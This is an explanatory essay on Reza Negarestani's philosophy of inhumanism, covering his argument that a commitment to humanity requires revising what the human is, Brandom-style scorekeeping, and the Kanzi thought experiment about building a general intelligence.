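# Negarestani's Labor of the Inhuman: How Reason Revises Its Own Ends

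## Negarestani's two texts and the terms they use

Inhumanism is a position in contemporary philosophy about what it means to be committed to humanity. The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani set it out in his 2014 essay "The Labor of the Inhuman" and built a theory of mind around it in his 2018 book *Intelligence and Spirit*. He argues that human beings have no fixed essence to protect or leave behind. They are distinctive because they can give and ask for reasons and change course because of them, and he thinks anyone who takes that capacity seriously will have to keep revising their idea of what a human being is.

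The underlying question is whether a reasoner can change its ultimate aims for reasons, or whether reasons only help it find better means to the aims it already has. The British philosopher Peter Wolfendale, who is close to Negarestani, gives an example in *The Revenge of Reason* (2026), a short web essay about his book of the same title. He retells a story that the mathematical physicist Jonathan Gorard told on Twitter. Gorard had always been the smartest person in the room, until he struggled with a problem that someone else on his course solved immediately. He concluded that he was not the person he had thought he was, and that he did not have to pursue pure mathematics just because people expected it of him. Applied problems interested him more. If he had decided to work harder instead, he would have kept his aim and changed only the means.

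A sceptic can say that Gorard had wanted interesting work all along and merely found a better way to get it. For Negarestani to be right, there must be changes of aim that this kind of explanation does not capture.

### From *Cyclonopedia* to *Intelligence and Spirit*

Negarestani first became known for *Cyclonopedia* (2008), a work of "theory-fiction", which mixes philosophy with invented narrative. According to *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le, 2019), a review article on his later book, Negarestani wrote *Cyclonopedia* under the influence of Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at Warwick in the 1990s. Land attacked the idea that human reason has any special reach, and he expected capitalism to produce a machine intelligence that humans could neither understand nor survive. In this context, "inhuman" means something outside human thought and indifferent to it.

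Negarestani changed direction over some years. In *Drafting the Inhuman*, an earlier essay on capitalism, he already described speculative philosophy as a renegotiation of human faculties and their limits more than a plunge into the abysses science has opened. In November 2012 he lectured in New York on whether there could be a genuinely modern philosophy of the inhuman, at an event his publisher announced as *Abducting the Outside* (2012). In an article in *Sophia*, Kersten reads the 2011 and 2014 texts on the inhuman as preparation for the 2018 book.

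The 2014 essay came out in two parts in *e-flux journal*. Negarestani (2014) asks what a commitment to being human consists of in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, and draws the consequences in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* (Negarestani, 2014). Urbanomic, a British press, reprinted the essay with a slightly reworded opening in *#Accelerate*, its 2014 anthology of accelerationist writing. Negarestani insists that nobody can even speak of inhumanism without first committing to the humanism of the Enlightenment, so the essay's inclusion in this anthology can mislead readers. Newson (2026), in *Artificial reason*, a review of Wolfendale's book, describes the anthology's accelerationism as a strain of anti-humanist technological optimism, and Land has an essay in the same volume.

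By 2014 Negarestani was relying on Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, two American philosophers of language and mind, and on the German idealists Kant and Hegel. He takes from Kant the idea that reason has needs of its own, from Hegel the idea that it determines itself, and from Sellars the claim that only reason can assess reason. He uses "reason" to mean a set of social practices of arguing and correcting, though he often writes as though it were an agent with a programme. He thinks these practices need not remain confined to biological creatures.

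*Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) is nearly 600 pages long and develops these ideas into an account of mind in general. In it, Negarestani uses a thought experiment about building an artificial general intelligence to separate what any mind must have from what human minds happen to have. Land's name never appears in the book, though Le reads much of it as an argument with him. Negarestani has published no comparable book since. In August 2026 Urbanomic still listed a collection of his writings from 2003 to 2018 as forthcoming.

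### The basic vocabulary

A *norm* is a standard for what people ought to do or think. A norm still holds when someone violates it, whereas a law describing a natural regularity has to be corrected when something fails to fit it. A driver who goes through a red light is in the wrong, and the rule still stands. If a dropped cup did not fall, physicists would have to correct their law. For Negarestani, rational beings can acknowledge a rule, while a cup simply falls, and because they can acknowledge it they can also object to it. A driver can stop at the light and then complain to the council that it is in the wrong place. He also separates norms from conventions. Someone who eats lunch at one in an office where everybody eats at noon has departed from a habit without making a mistake.

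Sellars's phrase *the space of reasons* covers the network of claims and actions that people can justify to one another or challenge. Suppose a pharmacist refuses to fill a prescription. A physiologist could explain her refusal by tracing nerve signals and muscle movements. The doctor who wrote the prescription will ask her why. She may answer that the dose is too high for a child, and the doctor may reply that this child weighs more than the pharmacist assumed. Their argument about the dose belongs to the space of reasons, but the physiologist's explanation does not, however accurate it is. Negarestani calls exchanges of reasons a game without a referee, in which the players have to work out among themselves which moves were good.

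*Sentience* is the capacity to sense and respond, and *sapience* is the capacity to give, ask for and act on reasons. A dog that has burned its nose keeps away from the stove. A cook who tells someone that the stove is hot takes on more than the dog does, because she must accept that the pan on it is probably hot too, and must withdraw the claim if somebody shows her that the gas has been off all morning. For Negarestani, the difference lies in what a creature can do, not in what it is made of. He allows that sapience grew out of sentience along a continuum and that natural causes may explain how, but he refuses to apply words such as "responsibility" to creatures that only respond.

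That refusal is open to dispute. Newson, discussing the similar line that Wolfendale draws, notes that some theorists of cognition find a rudimentary kind of valuing even in a slime mould moving towards sugar. She suggests keeping the link between reason and autonomy but dropping the sharp boundary, so that evolution produces many sorts of reasoner with varying degrees of autonomy. Negarestani could accept much of this as a history of reasoning, but he would still ask whether the slime mould can be wrong by its own standards.

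A *commitment* is a claim or undertaking that others can hold a person to, together with whatever follows from it. *Entitlement* is the standing to hold a commitment, which a person earns by being able to give reasons for it. Someone who promises to collect a friend from the airport at six has committed herself to setting out in time, whether or not she thought about traffic when she spoke. She is entitled to the promise if she can explain how she will get there. If she has also agreed to be at a school play at six, the two commitments are *incompatible*, because holding to one removes her entitlement to the other. Brandom pictures conversation as scorekeeping, in which each speaker tracks the others' commitments and entitlements. The most important point for Negarestani is that a commitment binds people to consequences they did not foresee.

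Translators render Hegel's word *Geist* as "spirit" or "mind". In *Intelligence and Spirit*, as Le explains it, mind depends on a community of agents who hold one another to norms in a public language. The status of a club treasurer is similar. She has no extra organ that makes her treasurer, but she can sign cheques and must answer for missing money because the members hold her responsible and she accepts that they may. Their recognition is not enough, however, because she must also be able to do the accounts. The philosopher Ray Brassier, endorsing the book, rejects treating spirit as either a separate substance or merely a social status when he writes that it "can no more be sociologized than it can be substantialised".

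### Humanism, antihumanism and inhumanism

Negarestani defines his position against two others, most clearly in *The Inhuman (shortened version)*, a later summary of the essay. He describes *essentialist humanism* as the view that humans have an unchangeable essence, which may be a biological structure, a fixed nature or a gift from God. His usual term for this view in the 2014 essay is "conservative humanism". *Antihumanism* deflates that essence by appealing to natural science or technology, or to a metaphysics in which a human being is one object among many. Negarestani objects that both views assume that to say what humans are is to describe a fixed thing, and that they disagree only about how much the thing is worth.

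Both camps then tell people what to do. Suppose a government must decide whether parents may alter the genes of their embryos. An essentialist humanist might object that the change would violate human nature. An antihumanist might answer that human nature is an accident of evolution and that changing it would destroy nothing of value. Each draws an "ought" from a description of humans and so relies on norms and reasons, although neither includes norms in its definition of a human being. Negarestani thinks this makes the quarrel a false problem.

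*Inhumanism* defines the human solely by the ability to enter the space of reasons and, through it, to settle and revise what humans ought to be. In the embryo case, an inhumanist has no ready answer. They would treat human nature as information about what is possible and with what drawbacks, and would base the decision on reasons that the parties could defend to one another and later correct. The prefix "in-" does not mean "against" or "outside". In the 2014 essay, Negarestani borrows Michel Foucault's image of man as a face drawn in the sand at the edge of the sea, a favourite of antihumanists, but in his version humanism itself produces the wave that washes the face away.

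If only the ability counts, a being need not belong to our species to be human. Negarestani calls "human" a transferable entitlement, which an animal or a machine could acquire by meeting the standards of rational authority and responsibility. People who grant it must then respect the newcomer's freedom to decide what it ought to do, since anything less would be slavery.

Newson cites Mary Midgley's 1978 observation that even those who deny that humans have a nature end up claiming that humans are naturally plastic. A critic could similarly object that defining a being by its capacity to revise itself is still a form of essentialism. Negarestani replies that the capacities he keeps constant are normative, meaning that they define what counts as a reasoner and do not describe how any particular body or brain works. This answers the charge of biological essentialism but concedes that something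 stays constant. He had already conceded this in the opening lines of the 2014 essay, where he says that inhumanism preserves "certain invariances".

### What Negarestani has said since

Negarestani introduces the short summary with a brief note explaining that friends had asked him the year before to condense the essay into two or three pages. He adds that he now has "some critical objections about this piece", which would need a longer post on another occasion. The surviving copy is undated but went online in January 2022, so he wrote the note between 2014 and then. In the summary he insists that intelligence makes no sense apart from what is intelligible, which is also a theme of his 2018 book. This may point to a date around 2018, but it is weak evidence. It is also unclear whether "this piece" means the summary or the original essay.

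He does not appear to have published the objections. He had an obvious opportunity on 26 December 2025, when he returned to the 2014 essay at the request of others in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Negarestani 2025). He restates the three positions in nearly the same terms, keeps the transferable entitlement and retracts nothing. Most of the text openly attacks Land, whom he accuses of treating whatever wins as justified by winning. He also answers Le, who had argued in 2019 that Land could meet every objection in the book. Since he wrote the piece as a polemic for oral delivery, the absence of his own doubts from it is little evidence of whether he still has them.

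The emphasis has still shifted between the two texts. In 2014 Negarestani described revision as a compulsion that humans cannot control, and argued that people should discard any commitment that blocks revision if they cannot update it, though he added that rationalism is no substitute for a political project. In 2025 he warns that a creature able to revise itself "can manufacture better errors as easily as better truths". He therefore wants procedures and institutions that subject each revision to counterargument and replication, and that keep a record so that others can contest and undo it. By "public" he means open to challenge, not subject to majority vote. He does not present this as a correction, but it reads like one, because almost all the danger he described in 2014 came from revising too little.

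In *Une finitude inhumaine*, a reply written in French, the artist Grégory Chatonsky accepts much of the case against Land but argues that Negarestani overlooks another kind of inhumanity, which comes from human finitude. He says finite beings never coincide with themselves, so they keep producing tools, symbols and machines that exceed them. This is an outsider's addition, and it has little effect on the argument about norms.

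Wolfendale is much closer to the project. Negarestani thanked him in the 2014 essay, and Negarestani and Brassier each wrote a preface for Wolfendale's book. In his March 2026 essay, Wolfendale doesn't mention Negarestani or object to inhumanism, but he carries their shared idea further into individual life. He argues that desires and projects, like beliefs, can conflict without our noticing. When people discover that they can't pursue both, their response helps construct a self, and there is no authentic self beneath it to uncover, in his view.

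On Newson's reading, Wolfendale also holds that every free being, whatever else it wants, ought to care about its own freedom and that of others. She objects that this still gives free beings one final goal, the endless revision of goals, and that it only renames what older ethical theories called the good. The same objection could also be made against Negarestani, because he wrote in 2014 that reason's main objective is to maintain and enhance itself.

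## Why committing to humanity means revising what it is

In "The Labor of the Inhuman", Negarestani tries to get from humanism to inhumanism without adding anything that a humanist would have to reject. If the argument works, people who sincerely commit themselves to humanity have already put their own picture of the human up for revision, whether or not they know it. He does not set the argument out in numbered steps, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

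1. To be human is to be able to enter the space of reasons.
2. To hold a commitment is to work out its consequences and update it in the light of them.
3. Nobody can read those consequences off in advance.
4. Only reasoning may revise the norms of reasoning.

Therefore, a commitment to humanity exposes every inherited picture of the human to revision.

If being human means being able to reason, then committing to humanity means committing to reasoning and whatever it requires. People who make this commitment have to find out what it requires, and what they find may not match the idea of humanity they started with. They can't protect that idea by appealing to tradition, biology or scripture, because such an appeal only counts if someone can defend it with reasons.

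"Exposes" is a weaker word than Negarestani's own. He writes that the outcome "will be radically revisionary to our assumptions and expectations". The premises show at most that any picture could fail, and a picture could in principle survive every test. To predict that ours will fail, he needs evidence about how such tests have gone in the past. Glass Bead's *Inhumanism, Reason, Blackness, Feminism*, a reply to inhumanism, mentions the discovery that the sun and the planets do not revolve around the Earth. That discovery is a good precedent, but only one, for losing a position that people had thought was theirs.

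### Keeping score

Negarestani relies here on Brandom's account of scorekeeping. In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom argues that the significance of an utterance is how it changes the score of commitments and entitlements. To understand a claim is to know what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle her to it, and what it rules out (Brandom 2018). Each participant keeps score for everyone, including themselves, and the scores can differ.

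Consider three claims:

- **B:** Whoever gives and asks for reasons is human.
- **C:** Only members of our species are human.
- **D:** This being gives and asks for reasons and does not belong to our species.

Suppose Ruth holds B and C, and Omar is keeping score. He credits her with both commitments and, for now, with entitlement to both. When he asks about B, she says that creatures who can answer for what they say are the ones we can hold responsible. When he asks about C, she says that everyone who has ever argued with anyone has belonged to our species, so she has never had reason to look for humans elsewhere. B and C together imply that whoever gives and asks for reasons belongs to our species, so Omar also records Ruth as committed to that, even though she has not said it and may never have thought of it.

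Then Ruth meets a newcomer, perhaps an animal or a machine, but certainly not one of us. They talk for several days. It catches a mistake in her reasoning about the tides, asks why she believes what she does, and withdraws one of its own claims when she shows that the claim is false. She accepts D, and Omar updates the score.

| Moment | Ruth's commitments | Consequences Omar adds | Ruth's entitlement |
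|---|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | B, C | Every reasoner belongs to our species | She can defend both claims |
| She accepts D | B, C, D | The newcomer is human (from B and D); the newcomer is not human (from C and D) | She can't be entitled to all three |
| She withdraws C | B, D | The newcomer is human; some humans do not belong to our species | She can defend both claims, as long as D holds up |

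Any two of the claims are compatible, but a single person who holds all three contradicts themselves. If Ruth held C and Omar rejected it, they would disagree, but neither would have contradicted themselves. Brandom takes from Kant the idea that a single thinker is whoever answers for a set of commitments as a whole, and so must remove those that are incompatible. Negarestani adopts this duty, quotes Brandom's remark that every consequence is "a change in normative status", and concludes that people who find an incompatibility among their commitments must do something specific to resolve it.

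Brandom treats commitment and entitlement as analogous to obligation and permission. Daniel Laurier (2021) argues in *Making "Reasons" Explicit* that this analogy can't be right, and he doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. If it isn't, Omar's table only describes Ruth's position, and her duty to repair it must come from somewhere else. Laurier would rebuild the theory around relations between entitlements and the commitments that speakers acknowledge. Ruth still has a problem on that version, since she acknowledges all three claims. It is less clear that Omar could hold her to consequences she has never acknowledged, which are the ones Negarestani cares most about.

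### Why Negarestani gives up C

The score shows that Ruth has to change something, but not what. In the lecture handout *Reasoning and Representing*, Brandom (2025) cites the philosopher Gilbert Harman's provocative claim that there is no such thing as deductive inference. Harman wanted to separate implication, a relation between claims, from inference, something people do. B and D imply that C is false, but Ruth can restore consistency by dropping B, C or D. Having to choose among such repairs makes it hard to turn revision into a procedure.

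In this case she has reasons for choosing. If she rejected D because it conflicts with B and C, she would be trusting a generalisation from past meetings over the meeting she has just had. That might be sensible after five minutes of conversation, but it is harder to defend after several days. She held C because all known reasoners had belonged to our species, and the newcomer is a counterexample. She held B because we can hold responsible anyone who can answer for what they say. The newcomer does answer for what it says, so it gives her no reason to doubt B.

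Negarestani's reason is more general. C ties humanity to a biological lineage, and he denies that a natural fact can settle on its own what anybody ought to do. Someone who kept C and gave up B would be an essentialist humanist. But Negarestani also says that a prescription not based on any description is mere whim, and he wants the descriptions to keep up with modern science, so a factual discovery such as D can unsettle a norm.

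Once we drop C, membership of our species no longer decides who is human, which is why the later summary calls "human" a transferable entitlement. "Entitlement" here means a being's standing to make claims and answer for them at all, whereas in Brandom's scorekeeping it means a speaker's standing to hold a particular claim. "Transferable" can mislead, because Ruth loses nothing when the newcomer acquires the title. If B is true, the newcomer was human before Ruth noticed, and she and Omar can add only their recognition. Negarestani writes that the right can be "granted or acquired", which leaves it unclear whether a being that meets the standard already has the right when nobody recognises it.

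Revising the word also brings new obligations. Besides respecting the newcomer's freedom to decide what it ought to do, Ruth may have to ask whether it can own property, or whether she may switch it off if it turns out to be a machine. Negarestani calls this spread of obligations a cascade.

### Is the definition of the human a stipulation?

Ruth could avoid this clash by reserving "human" for our species and calling anyone who gives and asks for reasons a "person". C would then be true by definition, B would be false, and the newcomer would be a person without being human.

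Whether this move is fair depends on whether "human" names a function or a particular kind of thing. "Clock" names a function, so a clock that uses a quartz crystal instead of a spring is still a clock. Gold is a particular metal, and another metal that did everything gold does would still not be gold. Negarestani treats "human" like "clock" because he distinguishes sapience from sentience by function.

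Negarestani argues that without the capacity to give and ask for reasons, being human is only a biological fact, which does not by itself oblige anyone to act in a particular way. He concludes that if people can commit themselves to humanity, the word must name something that places obligations on them. The argument is fairly strong against an essentialist who wants to derive duties from a genome. It is weaker against someone who thinks that suffering creates obligations, since a creature can suffer without being able to argue about it. Such a person can be committed to human beings as animals that feel pain, and the essay does not show that this commitment is empty.

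B, the claim that whoever reasons is human, is also only half of the first premise. Taken at face value, the premise also implies that whoever cannot reason is not human, which excludes newborn babies and people with advanced dementia. Negarestani speaks of an ability to enter the space of reasons, which might cover babies, since they will acquire it, but not people who have lost it for good. He could reply that a community may hold a place open for its members, much as it keeps a post for someone who is ill, but the 2014 essay does not discuss these cases. Ruth's argument against C requires only B. A cautious inhumanist could defend B without defending the other half.

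The argument still works if Ruth prefers to say "person". She can replace C with the claim that only members of our species have the standing of persons, and D will undermine that claim in the same way. But Negarestani would lose the link with humanism. He wants to show humanists that their own commitment leads to inhumanism, yet people who use "human" for the species can accept his conclusions about persons without revising their idea of the human. He comes close to admitting this difficulty when he says that revision may leave so few of the old traits that one should ask whether it is useful to call what remains "human".

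### Can anyone decline the commitment?

A person might also say that she never committed herself to humanity. Ruth may care about her neighbours, the newcomer and the tides without having any attitude to humanity as a whole. Negarestani says that a commitment amounts to an empty utterance if nobody explores its consequences. This implies that Ruth would have to explore the consequences of a commitment to humanity if she made one, but it gives her no reason to make it.

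According to the short summary, if what distinguishes humans is their capacity to determine and revise themselves, then we ought to commit to a collective project of doing so in order to remain intelligible to ourselves as humans. This "ought" binds only people who want to understand themselves as humans in Negarestani's sense, which someone content with ordinary work and family life may not.

Negarestani might answer that declining is self-defeating, because if Ruth explains why she declines, she is giving reasons and must defend them. That is right, but it commits her only to playing fairly in the argument she has joined. Someone can play a game of chess by the rules without owing anything to the future of chess. Negarestani needs a stronger commitment, because he describes humanism as a project to enlarge the space of reasons. He accuses people who stop revising of regressing from sapience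 to sentience. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, since a man who clings to C despite the evidence is reasoning badly about one thing and can still do his accounts and argue with his landlord.

The premise about commitments has another, more easily fixed weakness. A claim has endless consequences. Ruth's acceptance of the newcomer has implications for inheritance law, jury service and burial. If holding a commitment meant having worked out everything that follows from it, nobody would hold any. Negarestani's talk of "compulsively" elaborating consequences makes the problem worse. A more reasonable requirement is that Ruth answer for a consequence when somebody confronts her with it. The conclusion still follows, because a picture of the human is open to revision if anyone may challenge it and the people who hold it have to reply.

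Negarestani says the first thing to ask a humanist or a Marxist is whether their commitments are up to date. If they say yes, he would put those commitments through a "deontic trial", a review for missing connections, vicious circles and internal contradictions. He suggests modelling the trial on Brandom's scorekeeping or on the work of the logician Jean-Yves Girard. His main target is what he calls kitsch Marxism, which he thinks uses norms to criticise everything but never produces any.

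### Three reasons why consequences surprise us

Logicians call an inference *monotonic* if adding premises can never take its conclusion away. Deductive logic is monotonic. Let Γ stand for a set of premises, A for a conclusion and E for an extra premise, and let "|~" mean that the premises on the left give good support to the conclusion on the right. Reasoning is *non-monotonic* when there are cases in which

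Γ |~ A, but not Γ, E |~ A.

In words, A follows from Γ but not from Γ and E together. In Brandom's example, a dry, well-made match will light if someone strikes it. If the match is also in a very strong electromagnetic field, it won't light. If it is also inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks such fields, it will. Each new fact reverses the conclusion, though none of the earlier facts was false. Brandom thinks nearly all everyday reasoning and much of science work like this, with mathematics and fundamental physics as possible exceptions.

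Ruth's step from B and D to the falsity of C, by contrast, is a deduction, so no further information can undo it while B and D stand. She could have worked out years earlier that a reasoner from outside our species would mean that either B or C was false. The non-monotonic step came when she accepted D. She had noticed that the newcomer answered her questions and corrected her mistakes (Γ), and she concluded that it gives and asks for reasons (A). If Omar now discovers that someone who knew what she would ask had scripted the answers (E), her conclusion loses its support. If the newcomer then copes with questions that nobody could have prepared for, her conclusion is supported again.

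Negarestani says that entailment is non-monotonic for humanity because human beings work with rational norms, not natural laws. This explanation fails because whether an inference is monotonic has little to do with whether it concerns nature or norms. Reasoning about whether the match will light is non-monotonic, even though the outcome depends on natural causes. Mathematical proofs must meet strict norms, but adding premises never invalidates their conclusions.

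He also equates non-monotonic inference with *abduction*, the forming of hypotheses to explain something puzzling. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce first described abduction, and Negarestani calls it a kind of creative guessing, useful when evidence and resources are scarce. Ruth uses abduction when she wonders why the newcomer answers so well. She might guess that it understands her, or that a hidden operator is speaking through it, and each guess suggests something to check. Abduction is non-monotonic because new evidence can always overturn its conclusions. But some non-monotonic inferences are not abductive. For example, someone who expects a match to light is not guessing at a hidden explanation. Abduction can also surprise us in another way, because the evidence does not determine which hypotheses people will think of.

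Negarestani also mentions "enablement", the gaining of new abilities, which is different again. A child who can multiply and subtract can learn long division by doing these in the right order. She gains the new ability without inferring it from anything. Suppose the newcomer argues best in diagrams. Once Ruth has learned to read them, she can ask it questions she previously had no way to express. No list of consequences she drew up beforehand could have included the answers, because she lacked the vocabulary to write them down.

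New abilities therefore give the best support for the claim that nobody can foresee all the consequences in advance. Non-monotonicity isn't necessary for that claim, since people who accept the axioms of arithmetic are constantly surprised by theorems that follow deductively from them. It isn't sufficient either, since someone who knows about magnetic fields and Faraday cages can foresee every twist in the story of the match. Negarestani does conflate several things here, but any of them will produce consequences beyond what people expect.

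The confusion matters more for the kind of revision he can promise. He describes revision as washing away one portrait of the human after another, with no prospect of restoring them. This fits the growth of abilities, since people who have learned to read the diagrams will not go back to being puzzled by them, but it does not fit non-monotonic reasoning, in which a lost conclusion can return. If the newcomer proves to be a puppet, Ruth loses her reason for giving up C and can reasonably accept it again.

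### Can reasoning assess itself?

In the fourth premise, which Negarestani takes from Sellars, "revise" has to mean "change in a way that people can justify". A blow to the head might stop Ruth believing C, but it would give neither her nor anyone else a reason to reject it. On this reading the premise is close to a truism, because to justify a change is to reason about it. It still has some force against anyone who thinks that explaining what causes us to think as we do settles how we ought to think. If psychologists find that people are bad at estimating probabilities, this is important evidence about how we ought to estimate them, but it doesn't show that we ought to go on estimating them badly.

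So far, Ruth has changed her mind about who meets the standard for being human, but not about the standard itself. The premise also lets Negarestani go further. If being human is being able to reason, then people who change the norms of reasoning also change what being human consists of. As he puts it, "What reason does to itself inevitably takes effect as what it does to human". If Ruth and Omar used to count only spoken arguments as giving reasons, and the newcomer persuades them to accept a proof drawn as a diagram, they have altered the standard. They may also realise that they have been underrating members of their own species who think best on paper.

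This argument may seem circular, since anyone who argues that reasoning can correct itself has to rely on reasoning. But so does anyone who argues that it can't, and a critic who declines to argue has offered no objection. The circularity is also limited in practice. Ruth examined C using rules of inference that she wasn't questioning at the time, and she could later question one of those rules by relying on others. This doesn't show that her norms are correct, because if they all shared some deep fault, checking one against another might never reveal it. Negarestani can fairly claim that we have no better way to check our norms than reasoning, but not that reasoning is guaranteed to get them right.

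He adds that the norms of reasoning cannot all be written rules. Following Wittgenstein, he argues that if every rule needed another rule to say how to apply it, nobody could begin. People must at some level treat certain moves as correct and others as mistakes, and only later put some of what they are doing into words. This blocks the regress but supports a different criticism, that if the norms exist in what people do, whoever has power over what people do may also have power over the norms.

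### Reasons and power

Negarestani complains that as soon as anyone appeals to the better reason, the kitsch Marxist replies "who decides?", which he regards as a reflex that saves people the trouble of thinking. In scorekeeping terms, though, the question is a good move because it challenges someone's entitlement. Somebody has to judge whether the newcomer gives and asks for reasons, and colonial rulers who made such judgements about other people often profited from finding them deficient. The Glass Bead piece looks for an inhumanism that takes violence into account and then moves beyond it, which is especially necessary if an argument makes humanity depend on the ability to reason.

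Suppose a mining company wants the newcomer to work unpaid, and a panel appointed by the company finds that the newcomer only mimics reasoning. A critic objects that the finding suits the company. Negarestani can accept this objection. The panel's interest is an extra premise, like the scripted answers, and it removes the support the report would otherwise have given. Ruth and Omar now have grounds to ask for an independent panel.

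A more radical sceptic says that the independent panel is no better. Every verdict, hers included, comes from somebody's interests, and "justified" is only a label that the winners give their own verdicts. Brandom traces such arguments to Marx, Nietzsche, Freud and Foucault, whose *genealogies* explain beliefs by causes unrelated to their truth. He calls them the revenge of naturalism on rationalism. In the text of the same lecture, *Reason, Genealogy, and the Hermeneutics of Magnanimity* (2012), he places the challenge at the end of a century that began with Hegel's trust in a rational world and ended with Nietzsche's abyss.

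Negarestani replies by separating how reason arose from what gives it authority. He grants that reason is historical, social and rooted in practice, and claims only that the inferential links between norms do not depend on the causes that produced them. This answers one bad argument, that a belief is unjustified because it has a cause. For example, electrical currents fully explain the number on a calculator's screen, but that number can still be the right answer.

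The radical sceptic can instead argue that once we have listed the causes of every verdict, there is nothing left for "authority" to explain. Answering her by distinguishing causes from authority assumes that there are two things to distinguish, which she denies. Pointing out that she gives reasons herself doesn't refute her either, because she can say that she is borrowing our standards to show where they lead. She then can't claim to be justified, but Negarestani has not shown that anyone else is.

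Brandom tries to resolve this by arguing that causal and rational explanations complement each other. In *Genealogy and Magnanimity*, he takes from Hegel a contrast between magnanimous and mean-spirited attitudes. The mean-spirited observer resembles the valet in the proverb that no man is a hero to his valet. The valet helps the great man dress, sees his vanity and appetites, and concludes that nothing else explains his actions. The magnanimous observer can admit the vanity and still see someone responding to a duty. In the same way, the panel's verdict can have causes in its members' careers and also be a correct response to the evidence. The two descriptions are compatible, but that does not show that the magnanimous one is ever true. Brandom's fuller answer depends on how later people retell what earlier ones did.

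The 2014 essay does not close the gap either. In it, Negarestani says that the first task of rationalism is to find a conception of nature and society that leaves room for the autonomy of reason, so he knows that his fourth premise depends on work still to be done. He needs that work to answer the radical sceptic, but not to answer the critic of the company's panel, because her complaint is already based on an appeal to better reasons.

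The sceptic's position has a drawback too. If a member of the company's own panel listens to the newcomer, changes her mind and votes against her employer, the sceptic can say she was protecting her reputation. If she had voted the other way, the sceptic could have said she was protecting her salary. Because self-interest can explain either vote, it doesn't help Ruth and Omar decide which panel to distrust. They still have to talk to the newcomer to find out whether it can reason.

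## How a mind's conception of itself changes the mind

When Ruth drops the claim that only members of our species are human, she corrects a belief. In *Intelligence and Spirit*, Negarestani argues that such a correction also changes the mind that makes it, because what a mind takes itself to be is part of what it is. The Earth's motion did not change when astronomers gave up the idea that the sun goes round the Earth, but a mind that gives up an idea of itself may become able to do things it could not do before.

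Negarestani defines mind by what it does, as he did the human. Part of what a mind does is form a view of itself and act on it, so when that view changes, some of what the mind does changes too, and the mind has therefore changed. This is why he writes, on the second page of the book, that mind has "a history rather than a mere nature or past", a line that Le quotes. A glacier that grew, retreated and carved out a valley has a past, but no idea of what glaciers are played any part in those changes. Medicine has a history in the stronger sense because doctors have repeatedly changed their practice after changing their minds about what a doctor is.

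Some of this is ordinary psychology. A student who decides she is hopeless at languages stops practising and soon becomes hopeless at them. Negarestani needs more than such cases, because he thinks the self-conception is part of the ability as well as one of its causes. Accepting responsibility is likewise part of the club treasurer's role. A speaker who does not consider herself answerable for what she says is only making noises rather than claims. Moynihan (2019), in *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, another long review article on the book, compares this with growing up. People are not born adults and have to take on that status.

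The mechanism has limits. People become answerable partly by taking themselves to be answerable, but they don't learn much Greek by taking themselves to be fluent in it. A changed self-conception can also make a mind worse, as it did with the student. For such changes to be improvements, Negarestani needs a way to tell which parts of a self-conception to keep.

### Sorting the necessary from the contingent

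His method works as a loop, though he does not number the steps:

1. Make a model of what one is and what one can do.
2. Separate the features that any mind must have from those that this mind merely happens to have.
3. Treat the features it merely happens to have as open to change.
4. Try out alternatives and adopt the ones that work.
5. Make a new model, since the old one describes a mind that has changed.

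Suppose the clerks in a trading house do all their sums in their heads. They believe that calculating means combining figures held in memory, and that nobody can add more than about ten at a time. Then one clerk notices that their mistakes nearly always come from forgetting figures, not from adding them wrongly. Calculating requires a difference between right and wrong answers, but remembering every figure is only the way these clerks have gone about it. They start writing the figures down. Soon they can add columns of a hundred and check one another's working, which nobody could do before. When they next ask what it takes to calculate, they will have to describe people using paper, and they may wonder whether every step needs a person.

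Negarestani's undated talk *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, which overlaps with the book, describes the change as a collective project that moves from theory to experiment to application. People first ask which features are necessary, then look for ways to vary the rest, and finally build mechanisms and systems that support new abilities. They can mistake a contingent feature for a necessary one, as the clerks did with memory. Negarestani writes on page 23 of the book (quoted by Le) that a mind that recognises what is necessary about itself can revise structures it "previously deemed to be universal and necessary".

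Negarestani calls the structures that shape a creature's experience *transcendental structures*. In Kant, "transcendental" refers to conditions without which experience would be impossible. Negarestani also uses the word for things that merely shape some creatures' experience, such as their nervous systems, the grammar of their language, their scientific theories and their economy. People look at everything through these structures, even when trying to work out which of them they could do without.

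Negarestani therefore tries to get an outside view by treating human beings as a design for an artificial general intelligence, a machine with at least all the abilities that humans have. Someone building such a machine has to specify how it comes to understand things. In the talk, he criticises both the sceptics who think a mind needs human biology and the enthusiasts who think enough pattern recognition will produce one. He thinks both start from the same narrow picture of the human. He advises copying the functions of the human mind but not its particular structure, and continually asking whether a supposed function is only a human habit. In his conversation with Mackay at the book's New York launch in November 2018, he asks why such a machine would want to make coffee that tastes good to people. Enjoying coffee requires something like a human tongue, but being able to accept correction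 about whether the coffee is cold does not.

### Kanzi learns to speak

The book's central chapters follow an imagined automaton called Kanzi. Moynihan explains that Negarestani named it after a real bonobo that learned artificial languages and once signed for "stick" and "marshmallow" near a fire, then made itself a dessert. The idea of raising a machine like a child comes from Alan Turing.

At first Kanzi has sensors, a memory and some built-in goals, such as self-preservation. Le describes its first scene, which Negarestani borrows from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A fuzzy grey item comes out from behind another fuzzy item, approaches a black pattern and makes a noise. We would say that a monkey came out from behind a bush and walked up to a monolith, but Kanzi has none of these concepts. It does have a rudimentary sense of space and time, because it can locate things relative to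 itself and to one another, remember earlier impressions and anticipate later ones.

In the talk, Negarestani uses Kant's account of how a mind combines impressions to show what a creature like the early Kanzi lacks. The mind places each impression in space and time and retains earlier ones to form a stable image. To recognise several images as views of one object, it also needs a concept, a rule for what belongs together. The early Kanzi has impressions but no such concept. Negarestani compares this to building a toy robot out of Lego, where the blocks have shapes and colours but the builder needs a picture of the robot to know which blocks to use and where they go.

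"Fuzzy grey item" is our phrase, and Negarestani admits that he can describe Kanzi's awareness only by analogy with ours. He thinks this is harmless as long as each stage replaces part of the analogy with an ability that Kanzi really has.

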